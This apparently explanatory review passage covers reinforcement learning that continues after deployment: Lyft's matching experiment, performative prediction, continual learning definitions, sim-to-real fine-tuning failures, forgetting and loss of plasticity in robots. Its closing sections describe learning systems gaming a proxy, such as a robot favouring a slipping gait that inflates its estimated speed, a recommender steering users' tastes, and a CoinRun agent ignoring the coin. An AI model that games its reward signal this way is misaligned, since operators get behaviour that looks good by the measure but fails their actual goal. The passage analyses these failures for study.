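An invented example shows how the policy changes its own environment. Suppose a free driver downtown can expect to earn \$60. One rider wants a \$25 trip to a suburb where the driver could then expect \$40, and another wants an \$18 trip to an airport that is short of drivers, where the driver could then expect \$65. Leaving out discounting and cancellations, the suburban trip has a weight of $25 + 40 - 60 = 5$ and the airport trip a weight of $18 + 65 - 60 = 23$, so the system chooses the airport trip. After it has sent enough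 drivers there, they start queuing and expected earnings at the airport drop to, say, \$45. The airport trip now has a weight of 3, and the suburban trip is the better choice. Demand has not changed, but the policy has ended the driver shortage that made the airport trip worth choosing.

A simulator fitted to records of nearest-driver matching reproduces a shortage of drivers at the airport, because nearest-driver matching caused that shortage. If the simulator tracks every driver's position, it can predict that a new policy will create a queue. It is much harder to predict how many people will sign up to drive, or give up on the app, once waiting times change.

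Lyft had simulators but considered them imperfect, so it tested the system on the live market. It ran switchback tests, turning the algorithm on and off for a whole region at a time. The usual method, giving the new algorithm to a random half of the users, would not have worked because both halves share the same drivers, and a better-placed driver helps everyone. In a simplified version of the switchback test, the algorithm is randomly turned on or off for the first hour, the second hour gets the opposite setting, and the following week reverses both. Most measures took two to three hours to settle after each switch, so the real test periods had to last more than four hours, and the analysts discarded data from around each switch. The main experiment ran for a month in 2021.

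The share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13%. Riders cancelled 3% less often and gave five-star ratings 1% more often. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at over \$30 million a year. The company introduced the system in all its markets in late 2021.

These are the company's own figures, but the experiment was large and well designed. Behdin and colleagues credit the gains to the system's ability to adapt, but the experiment is weaker evidence for learning after deployment than they suggest. It compared the new system with the old matching method, which neither looked ahead nor learned. A system that looked ahead using frozen estimates from the previous month might have achieved much of the same gain, but Lyft did not report testing one. There is better evidence that the estimates followed the market. In Miami, they rose above the previous week's level on New Year's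 Eve, when demand was high and drivers were scarce, and returned to it by the end of the week.

Switching between algorithms every few hours also misses slow reactions, because a driver who takes several months to decide whether the work still pays will experience both algorithms throughout the experiment.

### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this kind of feedback to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an influential economic forecast would change the economy it described. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea into machine learning. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, if a bank predicts that a borrower is at high risk of default, it charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

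Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extended this to policies by letting both the transition function and the reward depend on the policy in use. Let $J(\pi; \pi')$ be the return of policy $\pi$ in the environment that results from deploying $\pi'$. A simulator fitted to data gathered under the old policy estimates

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}; \pi_{\text{old}})$$

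whereas the operator will receive

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}; \pi_{\text{new}})$$

The simulator can be perfectly accurate about the world it was fitted to and still get this wrong.

Mandal and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, $a$ and $b$. If the policy chooses $a$ with probability $\theta$, then $a$ earns $\tfrac12 - \epsilon\theta$ and $b$ earns $\tfrac12 + \epsilon\theta$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a deployed policy that has $\theta = 0.25$, $a$ earns 0.45 and $b$ earns 0.55, for an average of 0.525. In a simulator fitted to these data, the best policy always chooses $b$ and earns 0.55. But when the operator deploys that policy, $\theta$ falls to zero and $b$ earns only 0.50, which is less than the previous average.

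The operator can't see the mistake in the new data. With $\theta = 0$, both actions earn 0.50, so retraining gives no reason to change back. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best choice for the environment it creates, as this one is. A performatively optimal model does best after the environment has responded to it, and here that is the policy the operator abandoned. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers. They add that data from the current deployment generally contain no information about how another model would do once deployed.

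Repeated retraining may never settle on a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to one if the environment responds weakly enough to changes in the model and the loss function is suitably curved. Without such conditions, it can cycle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is above one half and 1 whenever it is below, so retraining on each new outcome makes the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A navigation app could behave like this if it sent everyone to whichever of two roads was empty at its last traffic update.

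Guarantees for changing environments usually leave this feedback out. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) points out that work on non-stationary reinforcement learning, including Wei and Luo's, typically assumes that the amount of change is limited and does not depend on the policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) adds that an environment may take time to respond, so its present state also depends on earlier policies. Lyft's two to three hours of settling are a mild case of this delay. If a policy updates every few seconds and people take months to adjust, the measured reward always depends partly on policies no longer in use.

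Feedback also lets a learning system succeed by changing people's behaviour. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which fits the model to people as they are, from steering, which moves people toward behaviour that suits the model. A recommender system can raise its score by learning what users like or by making their tastes easier to satisfy, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two.

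### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, give a more general reason why no training phase will be enough. Their 2024 paper sets out the argument, and Amii, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, summarizes it on a page about an earlier talk by Javed. They argue that on many problems, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which could not represent the best policy even with unlimited data. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls this obvious, because the world contains many other agents. An agent must therefore use an approximation suited to the part of the world it is in, and revise it when it moves elsewhere. Both men have a stake in the idea because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn this way.

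By this argument, an agent may need to keep adapting even in a world that never changes. Suppose a robot can store only one number, its estimate of the friction underfoot. It walks through a city where 1,000 steps on wet stone, with friction 0.2, alternate with 1,000 steps on dry asphalt, with friction 0.8. The city stays the same, but the friction under the robot changes as it walks. The best fixed estimate is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.3. If the robot instead measures the friction at each step and moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward the measurement, the error is 0.6 just after a boundary and shrinks by 10% per step, for an average of about 0.006.

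A larger agent could store a map of the city and would not need to revise anything. How often real agents are too small to do this is an empirical question, and the big world hypothesis refers only to "many problems". *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalizes the hypothesis, showing that any agent that is part of its environment has limited capacity compared with it. This result does not establish how much reward a given robot loses because of that limit.

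*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the hypothesis with a more optimistic one, the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, which holds that large models trained on different data are converging on the same representation of reality. Simulators might eventually converge on it too, in which case a policy trained in them would work in the real world without further learning. Growing computing power does not settle which hypothesis is right, because it also lets agents sense the world in finer detail, which gives them more to represent.

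### What "never stop learning" means

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines a continual reinforcement learning problem as one in which the best agents never stop learning. The definition starts with a set of basic policies, called a basis, such as every possible setting of the weights in one network. An agent is anything that switches between members of the basis in response to its history. It has stopped learning once it acts like a single member of the basis forever. The problem is continual if all the best agents keep switching.

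Abel and colleagues tested two agents in ten small grid worlds with the same layout of cells but different walls and rewards. At each step, the world switched to another with probability 0.001, so each world lasted about 1,000 steps on average, and the agents were not told which one they were in. Both agents used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state, and both took random actions 15% of the time. One always moved its estimates 10% of the way toward the latest result, while the other gradually reduced this fraction to zero. Over 250 runs, the agent with the constant fraction earned more on average, which Abel and colleagues call unsurprising. For that agent, a result loses nine tenths of its influence after 22 further updates of the same estimate, so it soon forgets the previous world. The other agent eventually becomes unable to respond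 to a new world.

Neither agent remembered recent events, though. The same ten worlds recur, so a frozen policy with memory could identify the current one and adjust its behavior, as Kumar's walking robot did with slippery floors.

The definition doesn't rule this out, because whether an agent counts as a continual learner depends on the basis. A frozen recurrent network that keeps changing its behaviour counts as one if the basis contains only policies without memory. But if the basis contains recurrent networks, the network is a single member of it and counts as having already stopped learning. Abel and colleagues prove that, except in a special case, changing the basis can turn any continual problem into a non-continual one. They argue that the choice isn't arbitrary in practice, since hardware and network design restrict it. That is reasonable, but it means the definition can't establish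 whether a robot's weights should change after deployment.

Behdin and colleagues use the definition to argue that a deployment is a continual learning problem if no fixed policy within reach is optimal and a reward signal is available, but their conclusion also requires conditions to keep changing. Suppose a factory replaces its rough floor with a smooth one and never changes it again. No single gait is best on both floors, but the best agent can change its gait once and then stop learning. For the conclusion to matter in practice, the changes must also reduce reward by more than continued learning does. Both requirements are empirical claims that will be true of some deployments and false of others. Behdin and colleagues give the example of a checkers program that plays perfectly and has nothing left to learn.

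### A pendulum that rusts

Their own experiment concerns outside changes in dynamics. An agent applies torque to a hinged rod and tries to swing it upright and hold it there. It observes the rod's position and its angular velocity $\omega$. The new element is rust at the hinge, which slows the rod at every step:

$$\omega_{t+1} = \omega_t + \left(\text{gravity} + \text{torque} - b_t\,\omega_t\right)\Delta t$$

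The damping $b_t$ grows roughly as the square of time, plus random noise. One agent learned throughout a single episode of 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, Behdin and colleagues saved a copy of its policy and ran the copy without further updates. They repeated the experiment 30 times.

On an ordinary pendulum, the later copies did as well as the agent that kept learning, because the best policy did not change. On the rusting pendulum, the copies got worse as the hinge stiffened, because they had never learned to apply the larger torques it needed, while the learning agent stayed close to the best possible performance. If damping grows in proportion to the square of time, it increases five times as much between steps 210,000 and 240,000 as between steps 30,000 and 60,000. A policy retrained at fixed intervals would therefore fall further behind in each interval than in the one before.

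The result is convincing but limited, because the frozen policies were easy to beat. Each had trained only under the damping that occurred before it was frozen, without deliberate variation, and had no memory from which to estimate the current damping. The experiment did not include a policy trained with domain randomization.

### Could the simulator include the changes?

Engineers could simulate the rust, train a policy with memory across the whole range of damping, from a clean hinge to a badly corroded one, and then freeze the policy. Kumar's robot coped with much faster changes in simulation, so the frozen policy should work unless the hinge becomes too stiff for the motor. The same approach should work for seasons and a city's weekly patterns, which repeat and leave records.

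For rare disasters, simulation is better than learning on the job, since a simulator can include a one-in-a-million event in every hundredth episode.

Simulation can also prepare a policy for unforeseen events if their effects resemble something that varied in training. Foam on a pavement, for example, mostly lowers friction. When the COVID-19 pandemic reached North America in early 2020, Lyft's demand collapsed while many drivers kept working for the first few weeks. A simulator that varied demand and supply separately could have produced that combination even if nobody had thought of a pandemic. It would have had more trouble reproducing the recovery, which differed by neighbourhood and income and was subject to further shocks from stimulus payments and petrol prices.

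The approach fails when a change acts through something the simulator doesn't model, such as the heat in Matsuzawa's motors, and it keeps failing until somebody notices and adds that to the simulator.

Sutton and Javed's interviewer raised a version of this objection, pointing out that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation and do well. Javed replied that engineers at such companies keep finding and closing gaps between the simulator and the road, and asked why the agent should not do that itself. He concedes a good deal here, because repairing the simulator and retraining the policy can work in a changing world. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a legitimate form of learning. But it is expensive, and it works only if the repairs are faster than the changes. A team that needs two weeks to make repairs can keep up with worn joints but not with a market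 that shifts within hours.

Changes caused by the policy itself are harder to simulate. A simulator can handle them when the mechanism is physical. With a model of motor heat, for instance, engineers could calculate the temperature that any gait would produce, including gaits no robot has used yet. When the changes come from people responding to the policy, engineers have to estimate those responses from how people reacted to earlier policies. As Mandal and colleagues note, a learner can observe the new environment only through the policy deployed in it.

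If the policy is frozen, the operator can manage this drift by deploying the policy to a few users, waiting for them to adjust and measuring the result. If the policy keeps learning, each later version depends on how people respond to the earlier ones. Engineers can run the learning algorithm against simulated people to see where it might lead, but if those people respond differently from real ones, the algorithm learns from different data and produces a different next policy. The simulated people then respond to a policy that the real system may never produce.

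## What happens when the policy keeps training on real data?

Simulation training produces acceptable behaviour over a wide range of conditions, but a deployed robot may meet only a few of them. A robot that trained on simulated ice, gravel and stairs might spend its first month on a warehouse's concrete floor. If its weights keep changing during that month, all the new data comes from concrete. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to do better on the data it has, and does nothing to preserve the robot's behaviour on ice.

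Suppose a policy sets the height of the robot's steps, $c$, from the roughness of the ground, $r$, which runs from 0 on a smooth floor to 1 on rubble:

$$c = a + b\,r$$

Suppose a policy sets a robot's step height in centimetres to $a + b \times \text{roughness}$, and training in simulation gives $a = 5$ and $b = 10$. The robot then lifts its feet 5 centimetres on a smooth floor (roughness 0) and 15 on rubble (roughness 1). The real floor has a roughness of 0.2 everywhere, so the robot lifts its feet 7 centimetres there, although 5 would be enough and would save energy. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. It corrects the step height on the real floor by moving the weights to about $a = 3.1$ and $b = 9.6$. This also lowers the step height on rubble to 12.7 centimetres, although the new data contained no rubble. If the robot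 needs 14 centimetres to clear the rubble, it can no longer do so.

Mixing simulated rubble into the training data prevents this. Training then finds $a = 2.5$ and $b = 12.5$, which suit both the real floor and the rubble. But these weights give a step of only 2.5 centimetres on a perfectly smooth floor, which neither dataset included. A neural network has far more than two weights, so it can satisfy many more conditions at once. Those conditions still share weights, though, so training on one can change behaviour in another.

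The example assumes that training at least helps on the real floor. Often it makes the robot worse there first.

### How a wrong critic spoils a good policy

As, Tirumala and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, studied this early failure in robots that start from a simulation-trained policy. They used Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm that trains an actor and a critic, as Peng and colleagues did for their robot arm. The critic estimates the return $Q(s,a)$ that follows action $a$ in state $s$. The algorithm keeps past experience in a store called a replay buffer and draws samples from it for two kinds of update. A critic update moves $Q(s,a)$ toward

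$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

which is the reward for the step plus the critic's own discounted estimate for the next state and action. An actor update makes the actions that the critic rates highly more likely.

One of the robots was a remote-controlled race car that had to park at a target as quickly as possible. It managed this in simulation, but the simulator modelled sliding tyres badly, and the real car often overshot. If training simply continues on the real car, the failure can develop as follows:

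1. The critic still gives each action the value it had with simulated tyres, so many of its estimates are wrong.
2. Some of the errors are overestimates. The actor update maximizes the critic's rating, so it favours those actions in particular.
3. The changed policy takes the car into situations that simulation rarely produced, where the critic's estimates are even less reliable.
4. The critic's next updates build on those estimates, because the target for one state includes the estimate for the next. The error grows, and the cycle repeats.

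As and colleagues call this a downward spiral. They reproduced it with a simulated car whose dynamics differed slightly from those in training, and compared the critic's estimates with the car's actual returns. With the standard algorithm, overestimates spread as performance fell, while most errors stayed close to zero with the settings they recommend.

They also derived a bound on the damage that a wrong critic does to one actor update. For any fixed policy and set of data, there is a critic on which the critic updates would eventually settle. Let $e$ be the difference between the weights of the current critic and those of the settled one. If the algorithm makes $M$ critic updates before each actor update, then

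$$\lVert \theta' - \theta'_{\text{eq}} \rVert \;\le\; \beta\, \lVert C \rVert\, q^{M}\, \lVert e \rVert$$

Here $\theta'$ is the actor's new weights, and $\theta'_{\text{eq}}$ is the weights that the same update would have produced with the settled critic. The learning rate $\beta$ sets the size of the actor's steps, $C$ measures how strongly those steps depend on the critic's weights, and $q$ is the largest fraction of the critic's error that can remain after each critic update. The distortion is at most the actor's learning rate, times its sensitivity to the critic, times the critic error that remains after $M$ critic updates.

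At deployment, $e$ jumps because real data move the point where the critic would settle. Every later change in the policy or the data moves that point again. The derivation treats both networks as roughly linear near that point and assumes that $q$ is below 1. It therefore explains the spiral and suggests a remedy, but it does not guarantee that a real network will be stable.

### The price of waiting for the critic

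Suppose each critic update leaves 90% of the error. An actor that updates after every critic update then learns from a critic with 90% of its original error. If the actor waits for 20 critic updates, only $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, is left. As and colleagues used 20 critic updates per actor update. They also cut the actor's learning rate from $3 \times 10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$, which makes each distortion another 30 times smaller. Together, the two changes reduce the bound by a factor of about 220.

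The two changes help in different ways, however. A lower learning rate shrinks the useful part of the actor's step and the distortion by the same factor, so it doesn't improve the step's direction. It helps because the policy changes less between episodes, which gives the critic less new error to correct. Waiting does improve the direction, but only if the critic learns fast enough. If each critic update left 99% of the error, 82% would remain after 20 updates, and reducing it to 12% would take about 210.

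This makes the actor learn much more slowly. The algorithm made 1,250 critic updates per episode, which allows 62 actor updates instead of 1,250. Each actor update is also 30 times smaller, so for gradients of the same size, the actor can move only about a six-hundredth as far per episode. Training was still practical. One of the other robots, an arm, reached almost perfect success at lifting a cube after roughly ten minutes, including resets and data transfer. The faster setting saved no time, because it did not improve the policy at all. But a slow actor could be a problem at a site where conditions change within minutes.

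### More than 100 training runs on three robots

The arm worked from small greyscale camera images. After simulation training, it found the cube but often failed to grasp it. The third robot, a four-legged Unitree Go1, walked at whatever speed and turning rate an operator requested. On the three robots, As and colleagues did more than 100 training runs. They repeated each experiment with three random seeds and removed parts of their method to see which ones mattered.

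Delaying the actor's updates mattered most. When the actor was updated as often as the critic and at the same learning rate, none of the three robots improved. The comparison changed the delay and the learning rate together, so it can't separate their effects.

In a warm start, the simulation-trained policy runs unchanged to fill the replay buffer with real experience before updates begin. The arm and the legged robot collected 5,000 steps this way, and the car collected 1,250. Without a warm start, the legged robot and the car lost a noticeable amount of performance early on, but the arm still learned well.

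Old data also made learning faster and more stable. In one set of experiments, each robot trained four times, and each later run could also use the real data from earlier runs. Performance rose on all three robots as data accumulated, although an operator would have to collect those data first. In another set, the replay buffer kept the simulated experience. Half of each training batch came from simulation at the start, and the share fell to zero over five episodes. This stabilized the critic without a warm start. The simulated share has to shrink eventually because the critic learns the wrong dynamics from simulated steps.

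Broad simulation remained important even when the policy kept training on real data. As and colleagues trained one walking policy in 8,192 randomized simulations running in parallel and another in 128. The two performed about equally in simulation, but on the real robot the policy trained in 128 was less stable and earned much less reward. The other walked well without any real training. In the main experiments, the team had reduced the range of forward speeds in simulation to a third of the usual range so that the legged robot would have something to learn. For walking, then, wider simulation could have replaced the fine-tuning. The cube and the sliding tyres are better evidence that real data can supply what a simulator lacks.

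A person had to put each robot back in position after every episode and monitor its safety. A system that learns throughout deployment would need to work without this help or have someone nearby.

### Rival explanations of the early drop

Policies can also get worse when the dynamics don't change. Many studies first train a policy on a fixed set of recorded experience and then continue training it in the environment the recordings came from. Performance often falls when this second stage begins, even though there is no reality gap between the two stages.

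Luo, Kay and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning from Offline Reinforcement Learning*, did this with simulated walking machines. They attribute the drop, which they call policy collapse, to a critic that overestimates the value of unfamiliar states. The collapse was worse when the recordings were less varied, even where the policies had started out about equally good. With the less varied recordings, keeping the old data in the replay buffer did not prevent the collapse, so retaining data is not a sufficient remedy by itself. Perhaps the variety from wide randomization in simulation also makes later fine-tuning safer, but As and colleagues compared their 8,192 and 128 simulations only before real training.

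Wang, White and White (2025), in *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, also suspect overestimation. In two of their three simulated tasks, every policy fell to near-random performance before recovering, and in the third, better policies fell further. More cautious algorithms largely avoided the drop but learned slowly. They point out that even a temporary drop may be unacceptable, for example in a hospital's heating system, even if the policy eventually becomes more efficient.

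Training can also fail when the critic underestimates actions. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024), two of three algorithms fell to almost 0% success on a simulated kitchen task after the researchers discarded the offline recordings, and never recovered. These algorithms give low values to actions missing from the recordings, because the recordings can't show whether those actions work. When online training begins, the low values enter the critic's targets for new experience, and the critic comes to underestimate behaviour that works.

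Overestimates and underestimates can both mislead the actor, because it learns from how the critic ranks the actions. Suppose walking on is worth 10 and stopping is worth 6. If the critic overrates stopping at 14, the actor learns to stop. Now suppose the critic rates stopping correctly, but walking on gives a reward of 1 and leads to an unfamiliar state worth 9.1, which the critic values at only 2. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target for walking on is $1 + 0.99 \times 2$, or about 3. This is less than 6, so the actor again learns to stop. Which error dominates probably depends on how the first stage of training treated unfamiliar actions.

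Both accounts support a warm start, because it lets the critic adjust before the actor learns from it. Zhou and colleagues collected 5,000 steps with the unchanged policy and then no longer needed the old recordings. They also found that continuing to train on those recordings slowed later learning. They call a drop in performance "unlearning" if the policy may recover from it, and "forgetting" if it destroys the original skill so thoroughly that recovery is nearly impossible.

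*Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) identifies a failure that begins in the actor. Some algorithms also train a network to imitate the actions in its data, which keeps the policy close to known behaviour. Once the original recordings are gone, the network imitates its own recent actions, which are much less varied. Its range of actions shrinks, so it explores less and the critic trains on ever narrower data. On two simulated tasks, policies that stopped imitating at the start of practice reached 85% and 71% success, while those that never stopped reached 40% and 19%.

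Islam and colleagues also tried a warm start of 25,000 steps. It prevented complete failure, but stopping the imitation still gave much better results, so the critic cannot be the whole explanation. Clearing the optimizer's stored statistics did not restore performance, so those statistics were not the cause either. Their fix worked only with networks that could represent several good actions for the same situation. Soft Actor-Critic does not imitate its data, so this failure does not explain the one that As and colleagues describe.

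Recent work with physical robots shows that the drop can be temporary or absent. In *SmoothRL* (2026), a small network learned to correct a frozen policy during real practice. On a box-opening task, the success rate fell from 30% to 20% after 150 episodes, then eventually rose to 90%. On a pen-capping task, it rose from 8% to 67% in the early phase. A team that judged the first task after 150 episodes might have concluded that real training did not work. *FORCE* (2026), which tests fine-tuning on a real arm, calls such "cold-start" collapse typical and includes a warm-up stage to counter it.

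### Catastrophic forgetting

An operator can see an early drop in performance because it affects the robot's current task. Catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data, can go unnoticed until the robot needs a lost ability.

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, studied tasks whose later stages an agent can reach only by mastering the earlier ones. A simulated arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a peg out of a wall and push another object around a wall, all in one episode. It could already do the last two tasks, but it lost the ability to do them while it practised the first two, and in the end it learned no better than an arm that had started with no skills.

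The researchers then stored situations from the original training, along with the original policy's actions in them, and kept training the actor to reproduce those actions. With this addition, the arm completed all four stages 80% of the time. In the dungeon game NetHack, the original policy scored about 5,000 points, and ordinary fine-tuning made it worse. A related method raised the score above 10,000 by comparing the new policy's actions with the original policy's in the situations the agent was currently visiting. That method failed on the arm because the original policy's actions were not useful in the first two stages.

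A delivery robot that fine-tunes its policy all summer may similarly forget what it learned in simulation about handling ice. The recipe of As and colleagues steadies the start of real training, but it would not prevent this forgetting before December, because the simulated experience is gone after five episodes. They measured reward only on the task each robot was practising, which would not reveal such a loss.

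If simulated ice stayed in the replay buffer permanently, the critic would keep learning from simulated dynamics, which is a drawback. Wołczyk's method for the arm may be a better compromise, because it preserves the old policy's actions on ice and leaves the critic free to learn from real data. But it can preserve only what the policy learned in simulation. If the best way to walk on real ice is different, the stored actions will keep the policy walking as it did in simulation.

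### Loss of plasticity

A network can also lose plasticity, its ability to learn. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia et al., 2024) distinguishes this from forgetting. A robot that has forgotten how to walk on ice may learn it again when winter comes, but one that has lost plasticity adapts poorly even with plenty of new experience on ice.

Their first test used pairs of categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A network learned to tell apart the two categories in one pair, then those in the next, and so on through thousands of equally difficult tasks. Networks with well-chosen settings classified up to 88% of the test pictures correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as badly as a linear model, which has no hidden layers.

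The second test trained a simulated four-legged robot with PPO, a standard algorithm that roboticists also use. The floor's friction changed every two million steps, and the robot had to adjust its gait each time. It did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. More surprisingly, PPO failed even when the friction never changed. The average reward rose for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode.

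The networks' weights grew steadily, and most of their units became dormant, meaning they almost never produced an output. A dormant unit also receives almost no correction, so it tends to stay dormant. This helps explain why the loss appears only over long training. Suppose each change of floor permanently made 1% of the still-active units dormant. After one change, 99% would remain active and the difference would be too small to notice, but after 100 changes only about 37% would.

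At fifty decisions a second, three million steps take about 17 hours, and 20 million take more than four and a half days. The ten-minute training of the arm by As and colleagues was too short to reveal a problem that develops so slowly. The learning agent on Behdin's rusting pendulum ran for 250,000 steps, which may also have been too few. Hours are only a rough guide, because the number and size of the weight updates probably matter more. A network trained in simulation may also have lost some of its plasticity during that long training run, before it reaches a real machine.

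Dohare and colleagues prevented the loss of plasticity with continual backpropagation, which resets a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random starting values at every step. Penalizing large weights also helped, but on the walking task the penalty alone kept the weights so small that the robot could not settle into a good gait.

Resetting units might make a robot more likely to forget skills it rarely uses. Units that matter only on ice contribute little during a long summer, so the algorithm could reset them as if they were idle. In another test, on images, Dohare and colleagues kept training on the old categories so that forgetting would not affect the result. The test therefore measures plasticity separately from forgetting, but it doesn't show how well the method preserves skills that the system has stopped practising.

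Researchers have since proposed several mechanisms for the loss of plasticity. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites work on dormant neurons, the curvature of the training loss, and churn, the unintended changes that an update makes to a network's outputs on other inputs. Churn would link the two problems, because the change in step height on rubble was an example of it.

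### Robots that got better with practice

Training on real data can still work. In *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning*, Smith, Kew and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned simulation-trained gaits on a real A1, the same model of four-legged robot that Kumar's team used. The robot learned to pace forwards and backwards on an outdoor lawn and to step sideways on carpet, memory foam and a doormat with crevices. After each attempt, it chose whichever direction would bring it back toward its starting point, so it could keep practising without a person carrying it.

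When the robot fell, a separate policy, trained in simulation on random drops of about half a metre, got it back on its feet. This recovery policy worked on all the test surfaces without further training, so it could stay frozen while it helped the other policy keep learning. Smith and colleagues emptied the replay buffer at deployment, which As and colleagues found risky. But Smith and colleagues also trained several critics and used the lowest estimate from a few chosen at random. This limits overestimation and may be why emptying the buffer did not ruin the policy.

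Some of the best results on robot arms began without a simulator. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) started with 20 to 30 human demonstrations of most tasks. During practice, a person could take over with a hand controller whenever the robot went wrong, and the algorithm also learned from these corrections. After one to two and a half hours of real training, the robots succeeded almost every time on nearly all the tasks, which included fitting a timing belt and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as policies that had only imitated the same amount of human data, and completed the tasks 1.8 times as fast. Half of every training batch came from the demonstrations throughout.

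Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, has used practice to train much larger models. π*0.6 (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. The robots then make several hundred attempts at each new task. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure and sometimes step in to correct mistakes. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success, and the training program uses these predictions to label each action as helpful or unhelpful. The model learns from all the actions and their labels. When the robot is put to work, the model is always given the "helpful" label so that it produces the kind of actions that had that label in training.

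This method learns from actions that a person or robot has taken, so overestimated values for untried actions are less likely to mislead the policy. On two of the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, real practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. On a stricter test, folding a T-shirt with its collar facing up, two rounds of 600 attempts raised the success rate to 97%. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. The early dip also appeared on a box-assembly task, where successes per hour fell after the first round of practice, then rose to twice the starting level after the second.

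Training happens in batches, with the weights fixed while the robots collect data. Each round restarts from the original pretrained model instead of the latest version, and trains it on all the data gathered for the task so far. Amin and colleagues found that this avoids drift. Restarting also prevents forgetting and loss of plasticity from building up over successive rounds. This is in effect periodic retraining, so its success is not evidence that a single network could update itself for months.

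A newer method from the company updates the system while the robot works, but changes far less of it. *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) describes a large frozen model that proposes a movement, and a small actor and critic that learn to adjust it. The small networks update hundreds of times a second, and training keeps the adjusted movement close to the original proposal. The company used them only for the most delicate part of each task, such as pushing an Ethernet plug into its socket. For that task, training took two hours and used 15 minutes of robot data. The median attempt then lasted 66 time steps, compared with 228 before this training and 146 for a human operator controlling the same robot.

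Freezing the large model protects strongly against forgetting, because an engineer can switch off the small networks and get the original policy back. But freezing also limits what the robot can learn. The small networks' adjustments can improve how it inserts a plug, but they are unlikely to teach it a task for which the large model's proposals are useless.

Pooling data from many robots would address the limits of any one robot's experience. The Chinese robot maker AgiBot proposes this in *Learning while Deploying* (2026), which uses a fleet's varied experience to train one general policy. If some robots work on ice while others work on concrete, the shared training data contain both. But if the whole fleet goes through the same seasons at the same time, the data will still have gaps unless the company keeps experience from earlier seasons.

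All of these projects measured improvement mainly on the tasks that the robots had practised. Learning to insert plugs three times as fast doesn't show how a robot would now handle a condition that only the simulator had covered. People also had to reset the scenes, take over when a robot went wrong, and judge which attempts had succeeded. Luo and Xu's team used a classifier to judge success from camera images instead, and Smith's robot computed its reward from its own sensors, using a position estimate that drifted over time. In each case, the policy learned from an approximation of the reward that a simulator would have computed exactly.

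## Does learning from real feedback preserve the intended goal?

A simulator can reward a walking robot for its true speed, but a real robot has to estimate its speed, often from the motion of its legs, assuming that its feet don't slip. Suppose one gait moves the robot at 1.0 metre per second without slipping. Another swings the legs fast enough for 1.2 metres per second, but the feet slip and the robot moves at only 0.9. Training on true speed in simulation would favour the first gait. If the robot then kept learning in the field from the leg-based estimate, it could switch to the second gait, and its measured reward would rise even though it was walking more slowly.

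Random sensor noise does less harm. If each reading is off by about 0.5 metres per second in a random direction, the average of 10,000 readings is off by only about 0.005. An error that depends on the robot's behaviour doesn't average out, and training steers the policy toward the behaviour that produces it.

Software systems also learn from stand-ins for what the operator wants. Behdin and colleagues list the feedback that deployed systems receive: recommender systems record engagement, ride-hailing platforms such as Lyft count completed rides, and coding assistants count accepted suggestions. But a person may watch a video to the end and regret it, or accept a line of code that later turns out to be wrong.

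### The right reward and the wrong goal

An exact reward doesn't guarantee the right goal either. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, the jumping game that Kenton and colleagues also used. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the game's only reward, worth 10. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

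The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. When Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. In training, getting the coin and going right had earned exactly the same reward, so the reward did not favour either, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

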